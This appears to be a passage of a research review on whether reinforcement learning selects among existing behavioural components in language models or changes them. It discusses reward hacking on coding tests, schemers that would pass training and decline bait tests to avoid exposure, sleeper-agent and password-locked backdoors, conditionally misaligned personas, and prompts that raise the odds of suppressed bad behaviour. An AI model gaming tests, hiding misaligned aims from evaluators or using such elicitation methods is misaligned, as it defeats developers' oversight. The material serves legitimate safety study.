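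*Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a bandit with two actions and two contexts. Each action's logit is the sum of a term that varies with the context and a bias that does not. The paper proves that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm with sampled actions, learns to choose according to context if the two contexts are balanced enough in training. Otherwise the bias dominates, and the policy favours one action whatever the context. RL on tag A alone is the most unbalanced case.

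Sharing varies a great deal among less artificial prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, fifteen system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) and two base models. They then compared how often each behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under other prompts. When SFT taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under the others. When the training prompt was the more unusual "Playful Mentor", the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under it than under the others, and with "Competitor" the difference was 34.6 points.

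The difference depended on how the network represented the prompts. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the network's average internal state under each system prompt and under its default prompt. The greater this distance before fine-tuning, the more the behaviour was confined to its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they reduced the distance by first training a model to respond under "Playful Mentor" as it would by default, the lead of 18.5 points disappeared. In the simplified network, this corresponds to making the features of the two prompts more alike, which increases S.

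Most of these models learned by SFT, but Zhao and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that could be fooled. All training used a system prompt for a programmer. The model never cheated before RL. Afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its replies under the training prompt, 54.7% under a generic assistant prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly banned cheating. No one had built cheating into this model as a component with a known weight, so the result doesn't test the mixture formula. But it does show that RL changed behaviour about equally under prompts that differ by much more than one letter.

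LoRA may have contributed to the sharing between tags. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what single-layer LoRA adapters added to the internal state of Gemma 3 12B after several kinds of fine-tuning. It compared the additions at 20 positions in a training example with those at 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter did little more than add one vector everywhere. If RL on tag A amounts to adding a vector that favours "Alice", that vector is also added under tag B.

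But it doesn't necessarily have the same effect there. In another task, adding a single vector to every prompt at the same position made the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The Alice and Bob experiment is worth repeating while training all of the network's parameters, to see how much of the sharing remains.

A preference for general changes also appears in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow subject, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. If the same holds for choosing between components, RL would change the choice everywhere unless something in training rewarded keeping the change narrow.

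### Where selection could have gone differently

The way the mixtures were built made it likely that RL would change the weights and not the components. GRPO could have removed Bob's refusals under tag A by teaching the model to write "I am Bob" and then answer the question, which would have changed Bob and earned just as much reward. But SFT had made each component nearly deterministic. If Bob refuses 98% of the questions tagged A, his responses give RL very little variation to learn from, while the choice of name varies as much as a two-way choice can. At the start of RL, the gradient on the log-odds between the names is then about 25 times as large as the gradient on Bob's log-odds between answering and refusing.

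A model whose habits were looser, or whose choice of habit was already nearly settled, could respond to the same reward mainly by changing its components. The theory's fixed components are a fair description of these experiments partly because Barzdukas and colleagues designed them that way. They acknowledge this, and they found it hard to remove several of the construction's artificial features at once. Even the language variant took repeated attempts before SFT produced the intended mixture. Geodesic cites the experiment as an empirical demonstration of its own toy model, but describes the trained models as synthetic and asks for more natural examples.

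How much of Bob was left after RL is uncertain, because Barzdukas and colleagues describe their measure of selection in two ways. In a remark on the main experiment, they report reading each name's probability directly from the model's token probabilities. In an appendix, they report generating greedy replies during RL and counting how many contain each name. A greedy count would put Alice at 100% even if she had only 51% of the weight on every prompt.

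The zero accuracy under tag B has the same weakness. If the model had sampled its replies, finding no correct answer in 500 would put the true rate below about 1%. With greedy decoding, it shows only that taking the most likely token at each step never led to a correct answer. The preliminary runs used sampling, which narrows the range of possible weights. Accuracy under tag A after RL was 0.60 in those runs, so if Alice gets 63% of the questions right, her weight must have been around 95% or higher. Several replies in a hundred could still have come from Bob, which would fit the slow decay of losing components under the ordinary gradient.

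The results also don't show directly that Bob was still intact. Barzdukas and colleagues argue that RL changed which component the model expressed and did not remove its ability to answer under tag B. The below-chance score with shifted answers supports them, but only with respect to the model's knowledge of science. A separate experiment with year labels also supports them, since a second round of RL brought out a component that had little weight after the first. But a component is more than the knowledge it draws on, and Bob's rule for tag B could have decayed while only Alice was being rewarded.

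The direct test is to begin the reply with "I am Bob" and see what follows. They used this test to check the mixture after SFT but don't report it for the model after RL. If the model trained on tag A still answered about 63% of the questions tagged B after that opening, RL would have made Bob rare but left him otherwise unchanged. A much lower score would mean that RL had also damaged the Bob component.

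## What can reweighting hide?

When a model scores well in training, the component that won may still behave badly on prompts outside training, and the components that lost may still have some weight. Suppose RL on questions tagged A has raised Alice's weight to 99.9%, and both Alice and Bob know every answer. The model then scores 99.9% under tag A, although Alice refuses every question tagged B. We also can't tell from the score whether Bob would return if a prompt or further training favoured him. One question tagged B is enough to reveal Alice's refusals, but finding Bob takes many samples or a prompt that makes him more likely.

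### The same training curve, different behaviour elsewhere

Geodesic simulated a case in which the training score cannot show which component of a model reinforcement learning has selected. The model either completes a task or fails it, and its three components are patterns of thought labelled ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The ineffective component mostly fails on all tasks, and the aligned one mostly succeeds on all of them. The misaligned component behaves exactly like the aligned one on training tasks but mostly fails on other tasks, where failure stands for anything the developers would not want.

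The aligned and misaligned components earn the same reward, so amplification widens the lead of whichever has more weight. Geodesic ran exact gradient ascent from three starting points. All three had a low success rate and differed only in how the aligned and misaligned components split the remaining weight. The runs looked the same in training, but only the one that started with more aligned than misaligned weight behaved well outside it.

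In the earlier worked example of a tie, the ineffective component starts with 80% of the weight and always fails. The other two components always succeed in training, but the misaligned one always fails elsewhere.

| Starting weights (aligned, misaligned) | Training score at t = 10.2 | Training score at t = 100 | Score elsewhere at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 5% | 88% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 10%, 10% | 85% | 99.3% | 49.6% |
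| 5%, 15% | 88% | 99.4% | 1.9% |

The top and bottom rows have identical training curves because swapping the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" does not change the updates. The even split learns slightly more slowly because the average reward rises with the squares of the weights. A very precise training curve could therefore show how uneven the split was, but not which component was ahead. Before RL, the three scores elsewhere were 15%, 10% and 5%. Training did not distinguish between the two components, yet it widened the 10-point gap between the highest and lowest scores to about 96 points.

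An exact tie is an idealisation, and a small difference could favour the aligned component. Geodesic suggests that a model with a scheming motivation might sometimes act on its real aims during training. The scheming motivation would then account for the rewarded actions slightly less well than an honest one, so the honest one could gain weight even if it started with much less. Under gradient flow this correction is very slow. If the misaligned component fails 1% of the training tasks and starts with 15% of the weight, and the aligned component starts with 5%, the aligned component overtakes it only at about t = 24,000, whereas the average reward is already about 98% at t = 100.

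Geodesic offers the simulation as an aid to intuition and says it doesn't prove anything about language models. Zhao and colleagues cite a milder case from practice, which OpenAI reported in 2026. Training rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures when it played a "nerdy" persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

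### Motivations that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris published the behavioural selection model, an attempt to work out which components might tie like this in a much more capable model. They use "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation inside a model that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

A researcher can estimate how strongly training favours a pattern by drawing a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent, the actions determine how many test cases pass and what score the agent gets from a reward model, which is a network that predicts human ratings. These two results add up to the reward, and the reward determines how much influence the pattern has after training. The researcher then works out which actions the pattern would choose and follows their effects through the graph.

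Mallen and Shlegeris focus mainly on motivations, patterns that favour whichever actions seem likely to bring about a certain outcome. Three classes of motivation can earn the highest possible reward.

| Class | Why it earns high reward | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | They want reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Probably keep following whatever incentives are in place |
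| Schemers | They want something that influence after training would bring, such as long-term power | Try to gain lasting power |
| Kludges | They combine narrow drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

Perfectly competent models from all three classes would choose the same actions in training, so reward cannot separate them. A model with the motivation that developers intended may even earn less reward. If some test cases are wrong, a model that sincerely tries to write correct code will fail them, while models from all three classes will find a way to pass.

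The starting weights correspond here to an "implicit prior", which covers everything except reward that makes one motivation more likely than another. Pre-training on human text is one influence. Another is simplicity, since a single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many special-purpose drives. A schemer also has to reason from its distant goal back to the current task, which takes time and may make scheming less likely. The number of long-term goals that would lead to scheming does not determine how probable those goals are. So the argument some people make, that scheming is likely because so many different goals would lead to it, is weak without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

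Developers also test models before release and discard or retrain the ones that do badly, which can break the tie between reward-seekers and schemers. For example, they might offer a model high reward for doing something plainly undesirable. A reward-seeker has a strong reason to accept, which would expose it, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to decline. Selecting models by such tests may therefore remove reward-seekers more reliably than it removes competent schemers.

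Mallen has since acknowledged that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of an AI's motivations. It also omits many of the specific ways a motivation could arise. Mallen also expects cultural processes to matter a great deal once AI systems are coherent enough to pass ideas to one another and build on them. If so, the weights at the end of training would be only the starting point for how motivations develop in use.

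### How rarely a suppressed component appears

If a component has weight w, the chance that it writes at least one of n independent replies is

1 − (1 − w)^n

With w = 0.001, the chance that at least one of a hundred replies comes from the component is 9.5%, so a test of that size would miss it about nine times in ten.

| Weight | Appears in 100 replies | Appears in 1,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
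|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | more than 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/w. Conversely, 3,000 replies without a single appearance show only that the weight is probably below 0.1%.

A component could plausibly still have a weight of 0.1% after long training. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.6, Bob still has that weight at t = 844. He then lowers the model's training score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so developers watching the score would see no reason to continue training. Yet a service that handled a million conversations a day would send about a thousand replies a day from a component with that weight.

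The arithmetic is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that an evaluator would recognise the component whenever it replied, but a conditional policy can behave just like the winner on the test prompts. Geodesic's misaligned component could write every reply on the training tasks without anyone noticing. The arithmetic also assumes that the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Setting the sampling temperature below 1 sharpens those probabilities, which makes rare components rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds between two tokens are squared. If a single token determines which of two components replies, as with Alice and Bob, odds of one in a thousand become one in a million.

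### When the prompt changes the odds

In the calculation above, it makes no difference which prompts the evaluator uses, because the component has the same weight on all of them. Wolf and colleagues drop this assumption, since their mixture covers the prompt as well as the reply. Write P₋ for the badly behaved component, with weight α, and P₊ for the well-behaved one. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component are

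α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is ten times more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore multiplies the odds of P₋ by ten. If α is 0.001, the odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, and P₋ produces about 1% of replies. If the prompt is a thousand times more likely under P₋, that share rises to about half.

Barzdukas and colleagues define their components only by how they reply. Bob assigns probabilities to completions but not to prompts, so only the reply can count as evidence for or against him. This is the special case of Wolf's formula in which all components give any given prompt the same probability and the ratio equals 1. The Alice and Bob transcripts meet that condition, but ordinary text rarely would, because people who write abusive replies, for example, tend to take part in different conversations from people who write polite ones.

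The two accounts can describe the same model at different times, with RL setting the weight α and later prompts moving the odds away from it. If the weights don't depend on the prompt, an evaluator needs only more samples to find a rare component. But if the prompt changes the odds, the choice of prompts can matter far more than their number.

Wolf and colleagues turned this into a theorem about models whose training has ended. They suppose that every sentence has a score for some kind of behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

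- The model's distribution over whole texts is αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, with α greater than zero.
- The expected score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, whatever text came before.
- In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is evidence for P₋ over P₊, worth more than β nats on average.

Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The prompt need be no longer than

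(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds by a factor of about exp(β), which is why the weight enters only through its logarithm. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10.6 sentences for a weight of one in a thousand and 17.5 for one in a million. Making the component a thousand times rarer adds about seven sentences to the bound, but an evaluator who relied on random sampling would need a thousand times as many replies to find it.

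Wolf and colleagues estimated the constants for models of the LLaMA family, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. They put log(1/α) between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. Even the largest α in this range is only about 1.5 in a hundred million, so someone sampling at random would need some 200 million replies for a 95% chance of finding the component. With ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is between about one and seven sentences. These figures are rough because they depend on the stand-in. For one chat model, Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues predicted that behaviour would change after about three sentences, close to what they observed.

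Wolf and colleagues also estimated β for the same chat model before alignment training, and the estimate was five times smaller. This suggests that alignment training may make unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, and the one about P₋ is very strong. It requires the bad component to behave badly after every possible prompt. Bob doesn't meet this requirement, because he answers properly under tag B, and neither does Geodesic's misaligned component, which does well on all the training tasks. So the theorem does not cover the conditional policies that make training scores misleading. The formula for the odds still applies to them, but raising a conditional component's odds has a bad result only where that component behaves badly.

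A second objection is to the assumption that one component writes the whole text. A model could ignore its prompt and pick each sentence independently, a bad one with probability α and a good one otherwise. No prompt could then raise its rate of bad sentences. This shows that a behaviour can have a nonzero probability without any prompt being able to make it more likely. It is not a counterexample, because such a model cannot be split into a component that is always bad and a remainder. Real models probably fall between these two cases, because they respond strongly to context but can also ignore parts of a prompt or change character halfway through a text.

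### Suppressed behaviour in trained models

Researchers first studied this kind of persistence in models they had deliberately given unwanted behaviours. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used SFT to train behaviours that appeared only in response to a trigger. According to Barzdukas and colleagues' summary, the behaviours survived later RL if the training prompts did not contain the trigger. We would expect this from policy selection, because two components that differ only when the trigger is present earn the same reward on prompts without it.

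*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) did something similar with skills. Its models learned by SFT to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a certain password, and a weak one otherwise. Many of the weak-imitation prompts contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would unlock the skill. A few good demonstrations often fully restored the hidden ability without the password. A mixture would behave the same way, since SFT can quickly raise the weight of a component that almost never appears in the model's own samples.

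In both cases the researchers chose in advance which prompts would bring out the hidden behaviour. The year-label experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes closer to showing RL itself suppress a behaviour. After the second round of RL, which used questions dated 2026, 96% of the replies came from a component that had produced a small minority of them after the first round.

More recent work examines side effects that nobody hid on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on code with security flaws. They tried diluting this code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code.

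| Share of flawed code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The last column shows results for the same questions with an added instruction to format the answer like the coding data. For GPT-4o, this instruction multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70. A second dataset consisted of recipes that were harmful if the dish contained fish and normal otherwise. When harmful recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned on three variants that mentioned fishing, seafood or the sea.

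The results fit Wolf's account, in which a code-like prompt is much more likely under the component that writes flawed code and so raises that component's odds. They fit a conditional policy equally well, in which one dominant component behaves well in ordinary conversation and badly in anything that looks like code. Dubiński and colleagues lean toward the conditional policy and write of "conditional personas". As with Helper and Refuser, we can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right.

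Further training on good data helped more than dilution did. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions, but was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, with the code-like format. The exact ratio is uncertain because 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (a hundred to each of eight questions from each of three models), and most of those ten were to two of the questions. But a tenfold difference matters for detection, because a sample of 800 answers, the size of a standard test, would include at least one misaligned answer about 96% of the time at 0.41% and about 28% of the time at a tenth of that rate.

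All of this was SFT, mostly on replies that the models had not written, whereas RL trains a model on its own replies. One experiment suggests that this difference matters. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions if it had written the training data itself, and to 21.6% if another model had. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found context-dependent misalignment in a model trained with RL from human feedback.

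A system prompt can also suppress a behaviour, again only partly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until it accepted every harmful request in their test. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. Yet even the original model, which refused every request by default, accepted 76.1% under a system prompt that contradicted its safety training.

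In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) examined how easily later training undoes earlier training. They used SFT to make small language models safer, then trained them in the opposite direction. Safety quickly returned to its original level, however long the first stage had lasted. A few steps on benign data also removed most of the misalignment from misaligned models. Models that had learned safety from less varied examples lost it faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

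A third stage tested whether anything remained of the behaviour that the second stage had removed. Huang and colleagues took models whose measured behaviour had returned to about its level before the first stage, and trained them on the first stage's data again. The longer a model had originally trained on that data, the faster it relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, emergent misalignment, and writing positive or negative film reviews. A misaligned model repaired by benign training could therefore relapse after very little harmful training, even if its test results match those of a model that was never misaligned.

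Suppressed weight cannot fully explain the faster relearning. Two mixtures with the same components and weights would learn at the same speed, whatever their history. Huang and colleagues derive an equation in which the speed depends on how probable aligned replies are and how they differ from misaligned ones. Choosing models with equal scores makes that probability roughly equal, so they attribute the faster relearning to a lasting change in the replies themselves. They could not measure that change directly in models of this size. If they are right, the first stage changed the components as well as their weights.

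## Does real reinforcement learning reweight existing behaviour or change it?

If RL also changes a model's components, as SFT seems to have done in the relearning experiments, a component's expected reward does not stay constant, and the component that has the highest expected reward at the start of training may not be dominant at the end. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much RL adds to what a model can already do. They have mostly studied mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer.

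Much of the disagreement depends on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that solves a problem in one try out of 200 on average will usually fail on the first try but has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL only reweights existing behaviour, anything the trained model can do should also appear in enough samples from the original model.

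### The evidence for reweighting

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to base models and their RL-trained versions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 tries. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one try per problem but fell with 256 tries.

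Policy selection can produce this crossing without any change in skill. Suppose one component always solves 50 of 100 problems, and another always solves a different 30. With equal weights, the mixture has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@256 of 80%. If RL raises the stronger component's weight to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@256 drops to about 57%, because often none of the 256 tries will come from the suppressed component.

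Yue and colleagues also tested more directly whether RL had produced new reasoning. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. For two of these problems, they computed the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k, so pass@k can detect new skills when a model has acquired them.

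Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data these base models learned from, so it is hard to trace where the amplified behaviour came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on known mixtures of data, which included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems solved with short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contains 1.8 million solved with code in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains 14 million solved in ordinary prose. An answer's layout shows which collection it imitates, so each format is a kind of visible component.

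RL on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, made each model settle on a single format. A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose the most. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A model with a billion parameters and the same three collections in its pre-training data switched to prose instead, although prose had been its least common format. The larger model was probably better able to get answers right without writing code.

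RL did not always favour the most accurate format. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. Another, pre-trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with similar proportions but moved to OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. This second model ended up less accurate than the first. If the components are fixed, a slightly worse one that starts out more common can remain more common for thousands of steps, which might explain the second run. It is harder to explain why two models with such similar starting proportions moved to different formats. Perhaps the extra data made the OpenMathInstruct1 format easier for RL to improve, but the experiment did not test this.

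RL also raised the accuracy of a model that had seen only TinyGSM and so had no other format to choose. Its answers became more uniform, down to the type of quotation marks. Whether this counts as reweighting depends on how finely we divide the mixture into components. At the finest level, every possible completion is its own component. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the base model assigns some probability to every possible text, and any change RL makes is a reweighting of texts. The reweighting claim is then true whatever RL does. It is informative only if the components are rules that cover many prompts, or if we set a limit on how rare a behaviour can be and still count as present.

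### What pass@k leaves out

In practice, k sets that limit, so the choice of k affects the answer. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, we can conclude only that its success rate is probably below 0.3%. RL can find much rarer successes, because a training run involves far more samples.

With a large k, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at one problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six such AIME problems that they could judge. They also found the same crossing in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests.

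An average score can also hide a new skill, a problem that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the "reranking illusion" in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Suppose 90% of a benchmark is familiar material, on which RL lowers pass@256 from 95% to 90% by reducing variety. The other 10% needs a new skill, and there RL raises pass@256 from zero to 30%. The average falls from 85.5% to 84%, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the model had learned nothing new.

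### Evidence that RL changes the components

The arithmetic experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues include a simple case of RL improving a component. One model had learned only to reason backward, so RL had no other strategy to select. RL on problems with six to nine steps still raised its accuracy on inversion problems of that length from 38.9% to 96.0%. RL on easier problems, with two to five steps, lowered its accuracy on those same longer problems to 25.6%.

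The same improvement looks much smaller when measured per step. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 88% of steps right will complete about 39% of problems with seven or eight steps, and one that gets 99.5% right will complete about 96%. RL could therefore raise a strategy's success rate substantially through small changes to the token probabilities within it. The component's expected reward still rises, which cannot happen under the theory of fixed components.

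Yuan and colleagues tested whether RL can also teach a model to combine skills. They invented 25 functions that transform text strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that pre-training could not have taught them. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately, then trained it with RL on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in RL.

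| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero | near zero |
| RL on pairs | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |

Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct answers, did much worse on the same pairs. It reached 15% on problems with two functions and never more than 2.6% on problems with three. If each component could apply only one function, no mixture of those components would produce a nested result. But the model already solved about 5% of the problems with three functions at the start, so the skill was not entirely absent.

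Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied even rarer behaviour. They trained a small transformer on an invented language with rules such as "dff becomes b", then used RL to teach it to reduce long strings to a target symbol. The model could write only 256 tokens per reply, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts that merged several rules. No pre-training example contained such a shortcut. On the two hardest groups, with 16 problems each, the pre-trained model failed in all 1,024 tries at every problem, while the RL-trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 tries.

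For roughly the first 5,000 iterations, RL mainly strengthened the use of single rules, so a study that stopped there would have found little except reweighting. Shortcuts then began to spread, and those that merged consecutive rules became more common than single rules at around iteration 12,500. ProRL, a 2025 study that Abdulsalam and colleagues cite, also argues that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

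Rejection fine-tuning led to shortcuts too, but most of them were invalid. It copies every step of a successful reply, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt, so it discourages a step that is more common in the failures. On a logic circuit simplification task, Qwen3-4B could find valid shortcuts within 16 tries after RL, while the starting model rarely found them in 1,024.

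Other experiments have found no such learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave their model chains of three to five small problems, with each answer feeding into the next. RL extended the skill to these chains when SFT had included chains of two, but did not help when SFT had included none, even though the model could solve each small problem alone. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed two skills together.

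The results conflict partly because the RL tasks rewarded different things. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of training, and Yuan and colleagues also saw almost no benefit from RL on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B either on single operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a data structure, or on tasks that interleaved them. RL on single operations gave little or no gain on the interleaved tasks. RL on the interleaved tasks clearly improved performance on them, and did about as well on single operations as RL on single operations did.

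Combining known skills is also easier than inventing a new method. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, it passed 60–70% of tests that combined features it had not seen together, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all tests involving qualitatively new kinds of motion.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

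By November 2026, one argument could account for most of these results. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of RL depends on what the model can already do. If complete solutions already appear in a realistic number of samples, RL mostly amplifies them. If the model has the separate skills but almost never combines them, RL can teach the combination, as long as some replies succeed and earn reward. If the model lacks a skill it needs, it usually needs other training first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that RL combined two skills only after SFT had taught each of them.

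Qu tested this account with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each test problem combined two to four operations, and a reply earned reward only if every step was correct. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, one of three small models, before and after 150 GRPO updates.

| SFT before RL | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
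| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The third model in the table performed both operations perfectly when asked for one at a time, but it never combined them, so RL had nothing to reward. RL raised the fourth model's pass@64 substantially, which amplifying common solutions would not do. The last model's pass@64 was already high, and most of its gain was in pass@1.

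Gemma 3 1B was an exception. After SFT on F and G separately, it too solved no test problem in 64 tries, but RL raised its average pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu then checked the 2,000 training prompts and found six that the model had solved at least once in 64 tries before RL. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to learn from. Measuring pass@k on a test set can therefore miss a behaviour that RL will find and amplify, because RL learns from a different and usually larger set of prompts.

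The second row of the table fits poorly with any theory that has neatly separate components. That model had seen G only inside combined examples. It used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. Qu acknowledges that measuring separate skills has not yet improved predictions over counting complete solutions.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from invented tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues used larger models and ordinary benchmarks, but they leave open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Pure reweighting looks like a fair approximation when good replies are already common and training is short, but a poor one when training is long and rewards tasks the model can only just manage.

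### When the components can improve

A component that improves can overtake one that started with a higher expected reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* models this for reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about how its work will be graded and acts accordingly. The alternative is a set of local habits, each of which earns reward in one training environment (a type of task with its own grading) without the model thinking about the grader.

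Let p be the probability that a reply contains reward-seeking reasoning. Let s_R be the average reward of such replies, and s_L the average reward of all other replies. The model's expected reward is

R = p s_R + (1 − p) s_L

With s_R and s_L fixed, this is an ordinary mixture of two components. *Physics of RL* lets both skills grow. Let z, x and y be the log-odds of p, s_R and s_L. Gradient ascent on R then gives

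dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

dx/dt = a_R p s_R(1 − s_R)

dy/dt = a_L(1 − p) s_L(1 − s_L)

The constants a_R and a_L, called "learnabilities", set how quickly each skill improves with practice. The factors p and 1 − p appear in the last two equations because a skill improves only when the model uses it.

Suppose reward-seeking initially earns 0.6 and local habits earn 0.3, the two are equally learnable (a_R = a_L = 1), and only 1% of replies contain reward-seeking. If the skills were fixed, reward-seeking would reach half of all replies at about t = 360 and eventually appear in nearly all of them. But local habits get 99% of the practice, so their reward catches up at about t = 5, when reward-seeking is still at roughly 1%. From then on, local habits earn more, and reward-seeking declines.

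Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it is learnable enough, even if it starts with no advantage in skill or a small disadvantage. When the two skills are equal, reward-seeking improves faster if a_R p is greater than a_L(1 − p), so at p = 1% it must be more than 99 times as learnable.

More environments make this much easier. In the extreme case, reward-seeking carries over fully from each of N environments to all the others, while local habits don't carry over at all. Practice in one environment then improves reward-seeking everywhere, so it learns N times as fast, and the condition becomes

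N a_R p > a_L(1 − p)

If learnabilities are equal and reward-seeking starts with higher skill, it is certain to keep its lead with at least 99 environments when it makes up 1% of the initial mixture, or 999 when it makes up 0.1%. Fewer may be enough because of its head start, but when its starting share p is small, the required number is always inversely proportional to p.

The simulations in *Physics of RL* use partial transfer and give a similar relationship, close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Other simulations in the post use environments that differ in difficulty and learnability, with less transfer between less similar ones. Reward-seeking still becomes more likely as the number of environments grows, provided it gives an advantage in skill on average and transfers at least as well as local habits.

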